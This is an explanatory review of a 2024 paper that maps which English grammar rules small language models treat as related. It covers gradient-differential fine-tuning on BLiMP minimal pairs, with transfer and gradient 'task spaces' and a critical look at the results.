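# Task spaces as a way to interpret language models, by Lucas Weber, Jaap Jumelet and colleagues

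## What did the authors ask, and what had they already found in 2021?

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word of a text is. *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces* (Weber, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to find out which rules of English grammar such a model treats as related. The work belongs to interpretability, a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained model arrives at its output. This is usually harder than counting how often the output is right.

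The paper's four authors presented it at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Bangkok in August 2024. Lucas Weber, the first author, did the work at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. Jaap Jumelet was at the University of Amsterdam. Elia Bruni of Osnabrück University and Dieuwke Hupkes of Meta share senior authorship and supervised Weber's doctorate. Weber defended his thesis, *Interpreting the Learning Dynamics of Language Models*, on 3 May 2024, two weeks before announcing that the conference had accepted the paper. Jumelet's thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models*, followed in December. In it, Jumelet (2024) asks whether language models have notions of grammatical structure like those of human speakers, and how a researcher could locate them.

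### The question

English words such as "any", "anything" and "ever" are negative polarity items (NPIs), which speakers accept only in certain contexts. They accept "John did not see anything" but not "John did see anything". Linguists say that "not" licenses the NPI. The NPI must also be within the scope of its licensor, the part of the sentence that the licensor affects, so "Anyone did not leave" sounds wrong despite the negation.

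Negation is one of several licensors. "If John sees anything, he will be surprised" is just as acceptable, although it contains no negative word. *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language* (Warstadt, Cao and colleagues, 2019) summarises a popular account of what "not" and "if" have in common, called downward entailment. In a plain statement, a listener can infer the general from the specific, so "she has been to Paris" implies "she has been to France". Negation reverses the inference, so "she has not been to France" implies "she has not been to Paris". Conditionals reverse it too, since "if you have visited France, you get a stamp" implies "if you have visited Paris, you get a stamp".

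A language model could judge both sentences correctly in two ways. It could learn separate statistical associations, one between "not" and "anything" and another between "if" and "anything", or it could learn a single generalisation that covers both contexts. An acceptability test gives the same score either way. Mistakes can sometimes reveal which the model has learned, but a model with a very high score makes too few of them to study. Weber and colleagues look at learning instead. If one generalisation covers both contexts, further training on "not" should change how the model handles "if", whereas if the model has only two word associations, that training should have little or no effect on "if".

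The example simplifies the linguistics. As Warstadt and colleagues point out, downward entailment does not cover questions or the scope of "only", both of which license NPIs, and no theory that unifies all the contexts is generally accepted. So a model with several partly overlapping rules would not necessarily have missed anything about English. Newer models may work in a similar way. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) found a common internal mechanism for constructions such as questions and relative clauses, but none for the various NPI contexts.

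### Parameters, gradients and minimal pairs

A neural language model consists of many numbers, called parameters. The smallest model in the 2024 paper has about 27 million. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and a number called the loss measures how poor the predictions are. The gradient lists how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. At each step, the training program uses the gradient to shift the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning means continuing this process on a smaller, more specific body of text after the main training.

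Researchers commonly test whether a model has learned a rule of grammar by using minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical sentences, one that follows the rule and one that breaks it. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Because the sentences share almost all their words, their length and vocabulary have little influence on the comparison.

The 2024 paper takes its minimal pairs from *BLiMP*, an English test set built by Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019). Linguists wrote sentence templates, and a script filled them from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. This produced 67 paradigms, each a set of 1,000 pairs that isolate one contrast. Some sentences are odd, such as those about people running around glaciers, but both sentences in a pair are equally odd. Twenty people judged each of five sampled pairs per paradigm. The majority chose the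 intended answer 96.4 percent of the time, and individual judges chose it 88.6 percent of the time.

Warstadt and colleagues sort the paradigms into twelve broader phenomena, listed here with simple examples of each kind of contrast.

| Phenomenon | Paradigms | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | 2 | The girls saw themselves. | The girls saw herself. |
| Argument structure | 9 | Ann visited Tom. | Ann slept Tom. |
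| Binding | 7 | Tom said that Ann saw him. | Tom said that Ann saw himself. |
| Control and raising | 5 | There is likely to be a delay. | There is eager to be a delay. |
| Determiner-noun agreement | 8 | Ann read this book. | Ann read this books. |
| Ellipsis | 2 | Ann has one red hat and Tom has two. | Ann has one hat and Tom has two red. |
| Filler-gap dependencies | 7 | I know what Tom found. | I know that Tom found. |
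| Irregular forms | 2 | Ann wrote the note. | Ann written the note. |
| Island effects | 8 | Which car did Tom wash? | Which did Tom wash car? |
| NPI licensing | 7 | Ann has not ever left. | Ann has ever left. |
| Quantifiers | 4 | There was a cat outside. | There was every cat outside. |
| Subject-verb agreement | 6 | The dogs bark. | The dogs barks. |

The text of the 2024 paper gives the number of phenomena as 13, but its tables list these twelve. Its authors treat each paradigm as a separate task and use the phenomena as a hypothesis about which tasks belong together. The seven NPI paradigms involve negation, "only", direct questions, and sentences with no licensor. None of them tests a conditional, so the paper's opening comparison of "not" with "if" is an illustration rather than a measurement.

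Rising BLiMP scores have made the question somewhat urgent. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The best model in their data equals or beats human judges on 7 of the 11 phenomena they compare. NPI licensing remains harder, with a median accuracy below 75 percent across models.

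### Language modelling as many tasks at once

The idea of using learning to test whether tasks are related comes from multi-task learning, in which engineers train one model on several tasks together. They hope for positive transfer, where training on one task improves performance on another. Transfer can also be negative, when tasks interfere, or absent. Researchers have offered several explanations for positive transfer. Training on related tasks gives the model more examples of the features they share. A feature that is hard to learn from one task may be easy to learn from another. And when the tasks are varied, their quirks cancel out, so the model learns to rely on general features.

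In most such research, the engineer decides which tasks to combine, in what proportions, and how many parameters they should share, which makes it hard to separate the effects of those decisions from the way networks learn. In *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem* (2021), Weber, Jumelet and colleagues pointed out that ordinary language modelling avoids this difficulty. To predict words well, a model has to handle word order, agreement and NPI licensing at the same time, and nobody prescribes how these tasks should interact. Linguistic theory provides the list of tasks and hypotheses about which ones are alike.

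For a first trial, the four authors chose NPIs and treated nine licensing contexts as nine tasks. A model has to learn which words are NPIs, which expressions license them, and how the two must be related in the sentence. The contexts differ mainly in the licensing expression. This matters for interpreting the results, because a model could transfer just the knowledge that "ever" is a restricted word from one context to another, without learning what the licensors have in common.

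The models were LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word while keeping a running memory. The authors trained five copies of a two-layer model from different random starting points, each for 40 passes, or epochs, over a portion of English Wikipedia, and averaged the results. They saved each model every 100 batches of text, about 371 times per epoch, to follow the learning closely. The test sentences came from Warstadt and colleagues. For instance, the model should give "ever" a higher probability after "A lady rarely" than after "A lady sometimes".

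They also needed to know how often each context occurs in the training text, so they searched the text for 160 NPIs and 30 licensing expressions. They used a parser, a program that recovers sentence structure, to check that the licensor and the NPI were grammatically related. On 200 hand-labelled sentences with more than one candidate, this procedure picked the right licensor about 97 percent of the time. The table gives these frequencies and the models' final accuracy, where guessing would score 0.50.

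| Context | Typical licensor | NPIs per 100,000 sentences | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | "Has he ...?" | 10 | 0.62 |
| Adverbs | "rarely" | 23 | 0.92 |
| Embedded questions | "whether" | 25 | 0.88 |
| Superlatives | "the nicest" | 32 | 0.78 |
| Only | "only" | 85 | 0.86 |
| Conditionals | "if" | 127 | 0.82 |
| Quantifiers | "every" | 179 | 0.86 |
| Determiner negation | "no" | 218 | 0.92 |
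| Sentential negation | "not" | 712 | 0.85 |

Accuracy rose steeply and then levelled off after about two epochs, so the authors confined the rest of the analysis to that stretch.

### Experiment 1: do rare contexts need fewer examples?

By the time a model encounters an NPI in a rare context, it has already encountered many in common ones. If it can reuse what it learned from those, it should need fewer examples of the rare context. For each context, Weber and colleagues counted the examples the model had seen when it reached 95 percent of its final accuracy. The model needed fewer examples of rarer contexts (the count correlated with context frequency at r = .89), so the authors concluded that it was transferring earlier knowledge.

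On its own, this is weak evidence, because the number of examples seen is the frequency of the context multiplied by the amount of text, so frequency enters on both sides of the comparison. If a model mastered all nine contexts at the same moment, after a million sentences, it would have seen about 100 NPIs in simple questions and 7,120 under sentential negation, and the correlation between frequency and examples would be perfect.

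The result is evidence against the idea that a model needs the same number of examples to learn every context. If each context took 500 examples, the model would master sentential negation after about 70,000 sentences and simple questions only after five million. But a model could learn rare contexts from fewer examples without any link between NPI contexts. The authors acknowledge that a model that encounters a rare context late in training has also been trained on more English of every sort, and this general knowledge may speed up its learning.

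There are also two smaller problems. Final accuracy on simple questions was 0.62, so the models reached 95 percent of it at about 0.59, barely better than guessing. Sentential negation is more than three times as frequent as any other context, so one point out of nine has a lot of weight in a straight-line fit.

### Experiment 2: what happens when the other contexts disappear?

The authors changed the training text to separate knowledge of NPIs from general knowledge of English. For each context, they made a corpus in which NPIs occurred only in that context. If a sentence contained an NPI in one of the other eight contexts, they replaced the sentence with a neutral one of the same length and kept the rest of the text. They then trained new models on these nine corpora and compared them with the models trained on the full text.

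The number of examples a model needs to reach 95 percent of its final accuracy no longer worked as a measure. A model that learns a context badly has a low final accuracy, so it reaches 95 percent of it very soon. A model that stayed at chance throughout would meet that threshold before seeing any examples.

The authors therefore measured the area between two learning curves, which plot accuracy on one context against the amount of training. For each context, they compared the curve of the full-text models with that of the single-context models, up to the point where both had reached 95 percent of their final accuracy. If the full-text models were ahead by ten percentage points throughout, the area would be 0.10 times the amount of training up to that point. The area is larger when the full-text models learn faster or reach a higher final accuracy. A positive area means that the other contexts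 helped.

The full-text models learned faster and ended with higher performance in seven of the nine contexts. The average of all nine areas was significantly above zero (t = 2.61, p < .05). Rare contexts gained more than common ones. Weber and colleagues report a correlation of .76 between gain and frequency, omitting the minus sign that this pattern implies.

This is much better evidence than the first experiment's, because both sets of models read the same amount of English and only the NPI sentences differed. It shows that what a model learns about NPIs in one context helps it in others. It is less clear what the model carries over. The frequencies in the table add up to about 1,411 NPIs per 100,000 sentences. Restricting the corpus to sentential negation removes roughly half of them, while restricting it to simple questions removes more than 99 percent. The rare contexts lost far more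 NPIs, so performance on them could be expected to drop more even if only familiarity with the words "any" and "ever" transferred.

The authors argue that the variety of contexts matters as well as the number of examples. Single-context models usually levelled off at a lower accuracy, even though they kept receiving new examples. This suggests that seeing NPIs after "not", "if" and "only" helps a model work out which features of a context matter and which merely accompany one licensor. That is a reasonable reading, but confirming it would require varying the number of contexts while holding the number of NPIs constant, which the experiment did not do.

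### What the 2021 study left undone

Jumelet later used the removal technique more widely. In *Filtered Corpus Training* (2024), Abhinav Patil, Jumelet and colleagues deleted the direct examples of 15 grammatical phenomena, one phenomenon at a time, and found that models could still learn them from indirect evidence, usually with only a modest loss. But deletion was a poor guide to which phenomena belong together. Dai, Zhou and colleagues observe in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) that in that study's Transformer results, removing one phenomenon's examples did not, on average, hurt performance on the most closely related phenomena more than on unrelated ones.

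The 2021 experiments had covered only one phenomenon, and extending the method to more would take a lot of work and computing time. Each comparison required filtering a corpus and training models on it from scratch. Dai and colleagues, who studied 15 phenomena, trained 270 small models to check their results, using about 5,700 hours of processor time. BLiMP has 67 paradigms, and each would need its own filter.

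The study also didn't show which context helps which. The authors removed eight contexts together and measured how much worse the model did on the ninth, so a gain for conditionals might have come from negation, from quantifiers, or a little from each of the others. Help from one context could also have hidden harm from another. To compare "not" with "if" directly, the authors needed to train on one task at a time and record the effect on each of the others, without building a new model for every pair of tasks.

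## How is a task space built?

Training a model on a single rule of grammar is difficult because no sentence involves only one. "John did not see anything" is an example of NPI licensing, but it also has English word order, a past tense formed with "did", and a verb that takes an object. A gradient computed from this sentence mixes all of these. Weber and colleagues call this problem linguistic entanglement. If a model got better at subject-verb agreement after ordinary fine-tuning on NPI sentences, the two rules might be linked inside the model, or the model might have learned agreement from the subjects and verbs in those sentences.

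Shared vocabulary causes a similar problem. If two rules occur in the same kinds of text or with the same words, training on one can help with the other even if they have nothing grammatical in common.

Weber, Jumelet and colleagues use minimal pairs to separate the rules. Their training method, fine-tuning via gradient differentials (FTGD), adjusts a model on one BLiMP paradigm while disturbing the rest of its knowledge as little as possible. They repeat this for all 67 paradigms and compare the results in a table, which is the task space. They call this procedure similarity probing.

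### Fine-tuning via gradient differentials

Each FTGD update has four steps:

1. Compute g+, the gradient for the grammatical sentences of the paradigm.
2. Compute g−, the gradient for their ungrammatical partners.
3. Subtract one from the other to get the gradient differential, gΔ = g+ − g−.
4. Keep only the parameters for which gΔ is larger than 0.001 in either direction, and update those using gΔ. All other parameters stay as they are.

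Here is the calculation for an imaginary model with three parameters.

| Parameter | g+ | g− | gΔ | Updated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | No |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Third | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | No |

Ordinary fine-tuning would use g+ alone, so it would change the first parameter most. But the first parameter affects both sentences equally, so it probably relates to something they share, such as their vocabulary. FTGD changes only the second parameter.

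The parameters that pass the threshold form the task's subspace. The threshold also makes tasks easier to compare, since measures of similarity become unreliable for lists of many millions of numbers. According to Weber and colleagues, the subspace contains 5 percent of the parameters on average and 81 percent of the "gradient mass", the combined size of the gradient values. The 5 percent doesn't match their plot of average subspace size during pre-training, where the scale ends near 2.5 percent for all three models. Weber and colleagues don't explain the mismatch, so 5 percent is best read as a rough figure.

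There is another way to describe what FTGD does, which the paper does not spell out but which follows from its formulas. A language model's loss on a sentence is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives that sentence. Subtracting the two gradients therefore gives the gradient of a single quantity:

loss(grammatical) − loss(ungrammatical) = −log [P(grammatical) / P(ungrammatical)]

Lowering this quantity makes the grammatical sentence more probable relative to the ungrammatical one. BLiMP counts a pair as correct when the grammatical sentence is more probable, so FTGD trains the model directly on what the test measures. The match is exact if the program sums the loss over the words, or if both sentences are equally long, as they nearly always are in BLiMP. Ordinary fine-tuning only makes the grammatical sentence more probable, and since the ungrammatical sentence has almost the same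 words, it may become more probable too.

The ratio also has no upper limit. Even after the grammatical sentence becomes more probable than the ungrammatical one, FTGD would keep pushing the ungrammatical sentence's probability towards zero, so the method needs a stopping rule.

### Does everything else cancel out?

FTGD relies on the assumption that the gradient of a sentence is a sum of "subgradients", one for each linguistic task. If two sentences differ in just one task, subtracting one gradient from the other leaves only that task's subgradient.

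The loss on a sentence is a sum over its words, so the gradient is too. The models in the paper read from left to right, so they make identical predictions for two sentences until they reach the first word that differs. When the gradients for "The girls saw themselves" and "The girls saw herself" are subtracted, the contributions of "The girls saw" therefore cancel exactly. The contributions of words after the difference cancel only approximately, because the model predicts those words from different contexts. In Warstadt and colleagues' example "The cats annoy Tim", the model predicts "Tim" after "annoy" in one sentence and after "annoys" in the other.

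It is less certain that a single word's contribution divides neatly into separate rules. The paper illustrates FTGD with "John did not see anything" and "John did see anything". Making "anything" more probable after a negation, which is the rule in question, would widen the gap between them. So would making "not" more probable after "did", which has nothing to do with NPIs. The gradient differential contains both changes.

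Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) give a more general account of this difficulty in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* In their theory, the probability of a sentence depends on both how likely people are to express its message and whether it is grammatical. A minimal pair isolates grammaticality because both sentences convey the same message. In practice, though, sentences with different words nearly always differ slightly in meaning. For instance, the language model GPT-2 gives a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually talk about one moon. Subtracting the gradients of these two sentences would therefore leave a signal about the number of moons as well as about agreement.

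FTGD averages over 850 pairs at a time, which should remove most such accidents, since few of the pairs will be about moons. Averaging does not help if the same irrelevant difference appears in every pair, for example, if every grammatical sentence contained "not" and no ungrammatical one did.

The same issue affects related methods. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) subtracts the activations (the numbers a network computes while processing a sentence) for one sentence in a pair from those for the other, then compares the results across pairs. The justification is that all other aspects of the two sentences are identical and cancel out, a stronger claim than Hu and colleagues' analysis supports.

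The need for minimal pairs also limits where researchers can use FTGD. Weber and colleagues suggest applying their approach to numerical reasoning and to concepts shared between languages, but they acknowledge that such pairs are uncommon outside linguistics. For numerical reasoning, someone would have to construct pairs that isolate one skill as cleanly as BLiMP's pairs isolate one grammatical rule.

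### The models and the training

Weber, Jumelet and colleagues trained three sizes of Transformer on a standard collection of English Wikipedia articles. They made 20 passes over the text and repeated the training five times. The table includes each model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next word. A perplexity of 28 means the model is about as uncertain as if 28 words were equally likely.

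| Parameters | Layers | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| 27 million | 3 | 65.21 |
| 70 million | 6 | 38.32 |
| 203 million | 12 | 27.61 |

These are small models, and Weber and colleagues say that none of them does very well on BLiMP before fine-tuning. That is a little awkward for a method meant to study models that make too few mistakes for error analysis, but it leaves plenty of room to observe transfer.

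For each paradigm, Weber and colleagues used 850 pairs (85 percent) for FTGD and kept the other 150 for testing. Every update used all 850, so the order of the examples could not affect the result. For the main training they had used Adam, a common algorithm that bases each step partly on earlier gradients. For FTGD they switched to plain stochastic gradient descent, which uses only the current gradient, so that earlier ones would not interfere. They stopped after 20 updates, or sooner if accuracy on held-out pairs was no higher than its average over the last five steps.

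Building a task space for one model takes 67 short rounds of fine-tuning, all from the same starting point. This requires far less computation than the 2021 approach.

### Does FTGD train one rule at a time?

Weber and colleagues wanted FTGD to be effective (improving the chosen task) and selective (leaving unrelated abilities unchanged). They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on the grammatical sentences, which updates every parameter using g+.

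FTGD did as well or better on all the BLiMP phenomena. This is a useful check that the method works, but the comparison favours FTGD because it trains on the contrast that BLiMP scores, using both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

Weber and colleagues tested selectivity by measuring perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text during fine-tuning. FTGD hardly changed it, but ordinary fine-tuning was highly disruptive, and the scale of the results plot runs to 700 percent of the starting value. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the subtraction and how much from updating so few parameters, since FTGD does both.

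Perplexity is also a rather coarse test. It averages over all the words in a text, so a model could get much worse at, say, reflexive pronouns with little effect on the overall score. Checking the other BLiMP paradigms would be more sensitive but still inconclusive, because changes on those paradigms are what the researchers want to interpret. If training on paradigm A improves paradigm B, the model may treat the two as related, or FTGD may have failed to isolate A. The researchers therefore need separate controls for simpler explanations such as shared vocabulary.

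FTGD also worked better on models with more pre-training. Weber, Jumelet and colleagues explain that the difference between g+ and g− is meaningful only if the model already knows something about the contrast. Maps of a model early in its training are therefore likely to be less reliable than maps of the finished model.

### Has the model learned a rule or a template?

The training and test pairs in each BLiMP paradigm come from the same template. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot be sure FTGD taught a model the intended rule rather than some peculiarity of these sentences.

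Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* that many of BLiMP's paradigms do have shortcuts. In four of the six on subject-verb agreement, the subject is next to the verb. The other two put a distracting noun in between, but the subject is always the first noun. A model could pass all six by matching the verb to the first noun, without having learned what a subject is. They consider about half of BLiMP's paradigms uninformative about sentence structure for such reasons. FTGD could strengthen such a shortcut, and testing on the held-out pairs wouldn't reveal it. The shortcut could also transfer from one agreement paradigm to another, making them appear to share a grammatical rule.

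Research on larger models suggests that uniform training data can have side effects too. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model on unrelated web text, before and after fine-tuning, and compared its activations on the first few words. The differences often revealed the topic of the fine-tuning, and adding them to the model's activations made it write text similar to the fine-tuning data. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because if every training example has something in common, a model can lower its loss by always predicting it. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the effect.

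A BLiMP paradigm is extremely uniform training data, so ordinary fine-tuning on one probably has the same problem. FTGD should avoid much of it, because the subtraction largely removes whatever the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences share, including their odd subject matter. The perplexity results fit this explanation. But subtraction cannot remove a peculiarity that distinguishes the grammatical sentences from their partners throughout a paradigm, such as the first-noun shortcut. Minder and colleagues' evidence is also indirect here, since it comes from ordinary fine-tuning of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

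Weber and colleagues say that the best remedy would be to test on sentences from a different source. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, ran a similar test for another purpose. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. In each run, they replaced 1 percent of the text with documents that a larger language model had written in various genres. Those documents contained about 3,000 sentences illustrating one BLiMP paradigm. They then tested the models on BLiMP itself.

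The original model scored below 50 percent on all nine paradigms that Renduchintala and Bhatia chose. Eight improved, and one on reflexive pronouns fell from 49 to 46 percent. Accuracy on NPIs in the scope of "only" rose from 20.9 to 69.4 percent. A control model trained with 1 percent of random synthetic text did not show comparable gains. So models can learn most of these contrasts from fairly natural text and apply them to BLiMP's artificial sentences. The test was not completely independent, because the prompts for the documents included the paradigm's syntactic template. It also doesn't show whether FTGD in particular teaches rules that carry over. Renduchintala and Bhatia also found that training on one paradigm improved results on some paradigms and worsened them on others, but they leave the explanation to future work.

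### Transfer probing

The first way to fill in a task space is to measure transfer. Weber and colleagues test the original model on all 67 paradigms, fine-tune a separate copy on each, and then test every copy on all 67. Each cell of the resulting transfer task space shows how training on one paradigm changed accuracy on another. The authors interpret an increase as a sign that the two tasks are related and similar, a decrease as a sign that they are related but dissimilar, and no change as a sign that they are unrelated.

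A model that starts at 98 percent can improve by only two points, while one that starts at 60 percent can improve by forty. To make such cases comparable, Weber, Jumelet and colleagues divide each increase by the largest possible increase and each decrease by the largest possible decrease.

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change | Normalised transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.85 | +0.15 | +0.5 |
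| 0.70 | 0.35 | −0.35 | −0.5 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | +0.01 | +0.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.29 |

In the third row, a change of one percentage point counts as much as an improvement from 0.70 to 0.85, even though it is only one or two of the 150 test pairs. Scores will therefore be noisy for paradigms where a model's accuracy is already nearly perfect.

The last row shows that a negative score can mean more than forgetting. A model that starts at 0.70 and forgets a rule entirely should fall to 0.50, the accuracy of guessing, for a score of only −0.29. To reach −1, it would have to choose the ungrammatical sentence every time. A strongly negative score therefore means that training on one task has taught the model to prefer the wrong answer on another.

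### Gradient probing

The second way is to compare the gradients themselves. This takes more memory, because the program has to store separate gradient values for each task. But it can distinguish tasks that don't interact because they use different parameters from tasks that interfere because they change the same parameters in opposite directions.

Weber and colleagues first measure how much two subspaces overlap, using Jaccard similarity. This is the number of parameters that both tasks select, divided by the number that at least one selects. Suppose task A selects the first, second and third parameters, and task B selects the second, third and fourth. They share two of the four selected parameters, so the overlap is 0.5.

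Weber and colleagues then compare the gradient differentials on the shared parameters by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, divided by the product of their Euclidean lengths. If A's values are (0.15, 0.02) and B's are (0.12, 0.05), the sum is 0.019 and the cosine is 0.97, so training on either task should help the other. If B's first value is −0.12 instead, the sum is −0.017 and the cosine is −0.86. The overlap is still 0.5, but training on each task now moves the first shared parameter in the direction that harms the other, so Weber and colleagues would predict interference.

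By basic calculus, a small update on task A improves performance on task B by roughly the step size multiplied by that sum of products. With a step size of 0.1, the log-probability preference for the grammatical sentence in task B would grow by about 0.0019 in the first case and shrink by about 0.0017 in the second.

### Do the two methods agree?

Weber, Jumelet and colleagues correlated the transfer task space with three versions of the gradient task space, one based on overlap, one on cosine similarity, and one on the product of the two.

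| Gradient measure | 27 million | 70 million | 203 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | .41 | .41 | .39 |
| Cosine similarity | .70 | .72 | .69 |
| Overlap × cosine | .51 | .50 | .46 |

Weber and colleagues expected overlap to be a weak predictor, since two tasks can share parameters without helping each other. Overlap also can't be negative, so it can't distinguish help from interference. Surprisingly, multiplying the cosine by the overlap made the predictions worse, even though two tasks with well-aligned gradients ought to affect each other more if they share more parameters. The predictions may have worsened because the overlap measure counts all selected parameters equally, so a parameter that barely passes the threshold of 0.001 counts as much as one with a difference of 0.15.

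A correlation of .70 means that cosine similarity accounts for about half of the variation in transfer. It could hardly account for all of it, because training on A may help B more than training on B helps A, while their cosine similarity is the same in both directions. The agreement is reassuring about the calculations and suggests that gradients can stand in for transfer to some extent. But it is not independent evidence that the maps are right, because both methods use the same gradient differentials from the same sentences, so a shortcut in the templates or an imperfect subtraction would affect them both.

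Both kinds of map also depend on the tasks people chose to include. Weber and colleagues describe the 67 paradigms as "anchors" that span the space, and they regard this as a major weakness. Linguists drew the boundaries between the paradigms, and a model may divide English differently. If a model handled half the sentences in a paradigm one way and half another, the map would show only the average. Weber and colleagues think anchors derived from the model itself would probably give a more accurate map, but they do not propose a way to find them.

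## Which grammar rules do the models treat as related?

To see whether their maps follow linguists' categories, Weber and colleagues turned BLiMP's twelve phenomena into a hypothesis space, a table of the similarities that a theory predicts. Two paradigms count as similar if they belong to the same phenomenon and dissimilar otherwise. The researchers then correlated this table with the task spaces they had measured.

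As a control, they did the same with two tables based on vocabulary. One counts the words two paradigms share. The other uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one paradigm's word frequencies would have to shift to match the other's.

| Task space | Compared with | 27 million | 70 million | 203 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | BLiMP's phenomena | .27 | .29 | .33 |
| Transfer | Shared words | .17 | .15 | .16 |
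| Transfer | Word-frequency distance | .13 | .17 | .13 |
| Gradient (cosine) | BLiMP's phenomena | .40 | .43 | .44 |
| Gradient (cosine) | Shared words | .20 | .19 | .18 |
| Gradient (cosine) | Word-frequency distance | .20 | .25 | .27 |

The phenomena predict both maps better than vocabulary does, and the match improves a little as the models grow. The correlations are still modest. A correlation of .33 accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in transfer, and one of .44 accounts for about 19 percent of the variation in gradient similarity.

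These figures are low partly because only 189 of the 2,211 pairs of paradigms belong to the same phenomenon, and the classification predicts no differences among the other 2,022. With so few pairs sharing a phenomenon, a correlation of .33 means that those pairs score about 1.2 standard deviations higher than the rest, which is a large gap. (This assumes that the comparison leaves out the diagonal of the table, where each paradigm is compared with itself.) Even so, the phenomena leave most of the variation between pairs unexplained.

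Weber and colleagues don't report how much of the match remains after controlling for vocabulary. Paradigms from the same phenomenon often use similar words, so the two explanations overlap. This overlap is unlikely to explain the whole match, because even if the phenomena and the word-frequency distances correlated at .5, the largest model's gradient correlation would fall only from .44 to about .37.

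### Three patterns

The averages for individual phenomena are more informative. For each one, the table gives the mean normalised transfer (from −1 to 1) between its paradigms, plus or minus the standard deviation.

| Phenomenon | 27 million | 203 million |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement | .24 ± .12 | .56 ± .23 |
| Subject-verb agreement | .05 ± .32 | .33 ± .12 |
| Ellipsis | .39 ± .06 | .60 ± .02 |
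| Quantifiers | .19 ± .38 | .48 ± .36 |
| NPI licensing | .20 ± .44 | .20 ± .36 |
| Island effects | .13 ± .52 | .21 ± .47 |
| Anaphor agreement | .07 ± .19 | .11 ± .36 |
| Argument structure | .02 ± .18 | .07 ± .25 |
| Binding | .03 ± .19 | .03 ± .26 |
| Control and raising | −.07 ± .33 | −.01 ± .44 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | .03 ± 1.0 | .05 ± 1.0 |
| Irregular forms | −.42 ± .41 | −.97 ± .05 |

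Training the model on one paradigm of determiner-noun agreement helps with the others. Weber and colleagues conclude that the model has learned the general rule, and they draw the same conclusion for subject-verb agreement, ellipsis and quantifiers. The evidence for ellipsis is weak because BLiMP has only two ellipsis paradigms, so there is only one pair to compare.

For filler-gap dependencies and irregular forms, training the model on some paradigms makes it much worse at others from the same phenomenon. The researchers attribute this to the model finding groups of similar paradigms but being unable to reconcile those groups. The irregular forms phenomenon, like ellipsis, has just two paradigms, and training the largest model on either one almost completely reverses its preferences on the other.

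Binding, which concerns which antecedents pronouns such as "herself" can have, shows almost no interaction. According to Weber and colleagues, the model has a separate solution for each paradigm. That need not be a failure, because the seven paradigms have little in common on the surface, though all illustrate one principle of Noam Chomsky's theory. One contrasts "herself" with "himself", while another contrasts "Stacy imagines herself praising this actress" with a version that has "praises". A speaker could judge the second pair by knowing which verb forms can follow "imagines herself".

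NPI licensing stays near .20 at every size. This is weaker than the 2021 study suggested, where NPIs in other contexts helped in seven of nine cases. The results are hard to compare because the earlier study included contexts that BLiMP lacks, such as conditionals and superlatives. BLiMP's NPI paradigms also differ from one another. Two of them replace "ever" with another adverb, so a model can pass by preferring the sentence without "ever". The other five have "ever" in both sentences and change the licensor or its position, so that preference doesn't help.

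Weber and colleagues conclude that larger models generalise better to the overarching phenomenon. The agreement scores support this, but the score for irregular forms fell from −.42 to −.97. Both changes could also occur because larger models respond better to FTGD. Tuning that has a stronger effect on its target will probably also have stronger side effects, both helpful and harmful. Cosine similarity depends only on the direction of the gradients, so it should be less sensitive to the strength of the effect, and its match with the phenomena rose by just .04.

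### Has the model learned a rule or a preference for a word?

A simpler explanation for the conflicts may be that some paradigms require opposite choices. In a filler-gap dependency, a word such as "what" or "who" is understood in a later position that is left empty. In "I know what Tom found", "what" is the object of "found", and the gap is after the verb. BLiMP tests this by exchanging "who" or "what" for "that", and the correct word depends on the paradigm. The two paradigms for irregular forms are opposed in a similar way, as these simplified versions of pairs from Warstadt and colleagues show.

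| Acceptable | Unacceptable | What the pair rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ann knows that Tom found the keys. | Ann knows what Tom found the keys. | "that" |
| Ann knows what Tom found. | Ann knows that Tom found. | "what" |
| The broken cup was blue. | The broke cup was blue. | participle |
| Ann hid the letter. | Ann hidden the letter. | past tense |

A model that had learned how fillers and gaps go together would get the first two pairs right. But tuning a model on only the first kind of pair could just teach it to prefer "that", which would make it fail on the second.

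FTGD seems likely to encourage this. After "Ann knows", both "that" and "what" can begin a grammatical clause, and only the later words show whether that clause has a gap. The gradient differential nevertheless makes "that" more probable and "what" less probable at that point.

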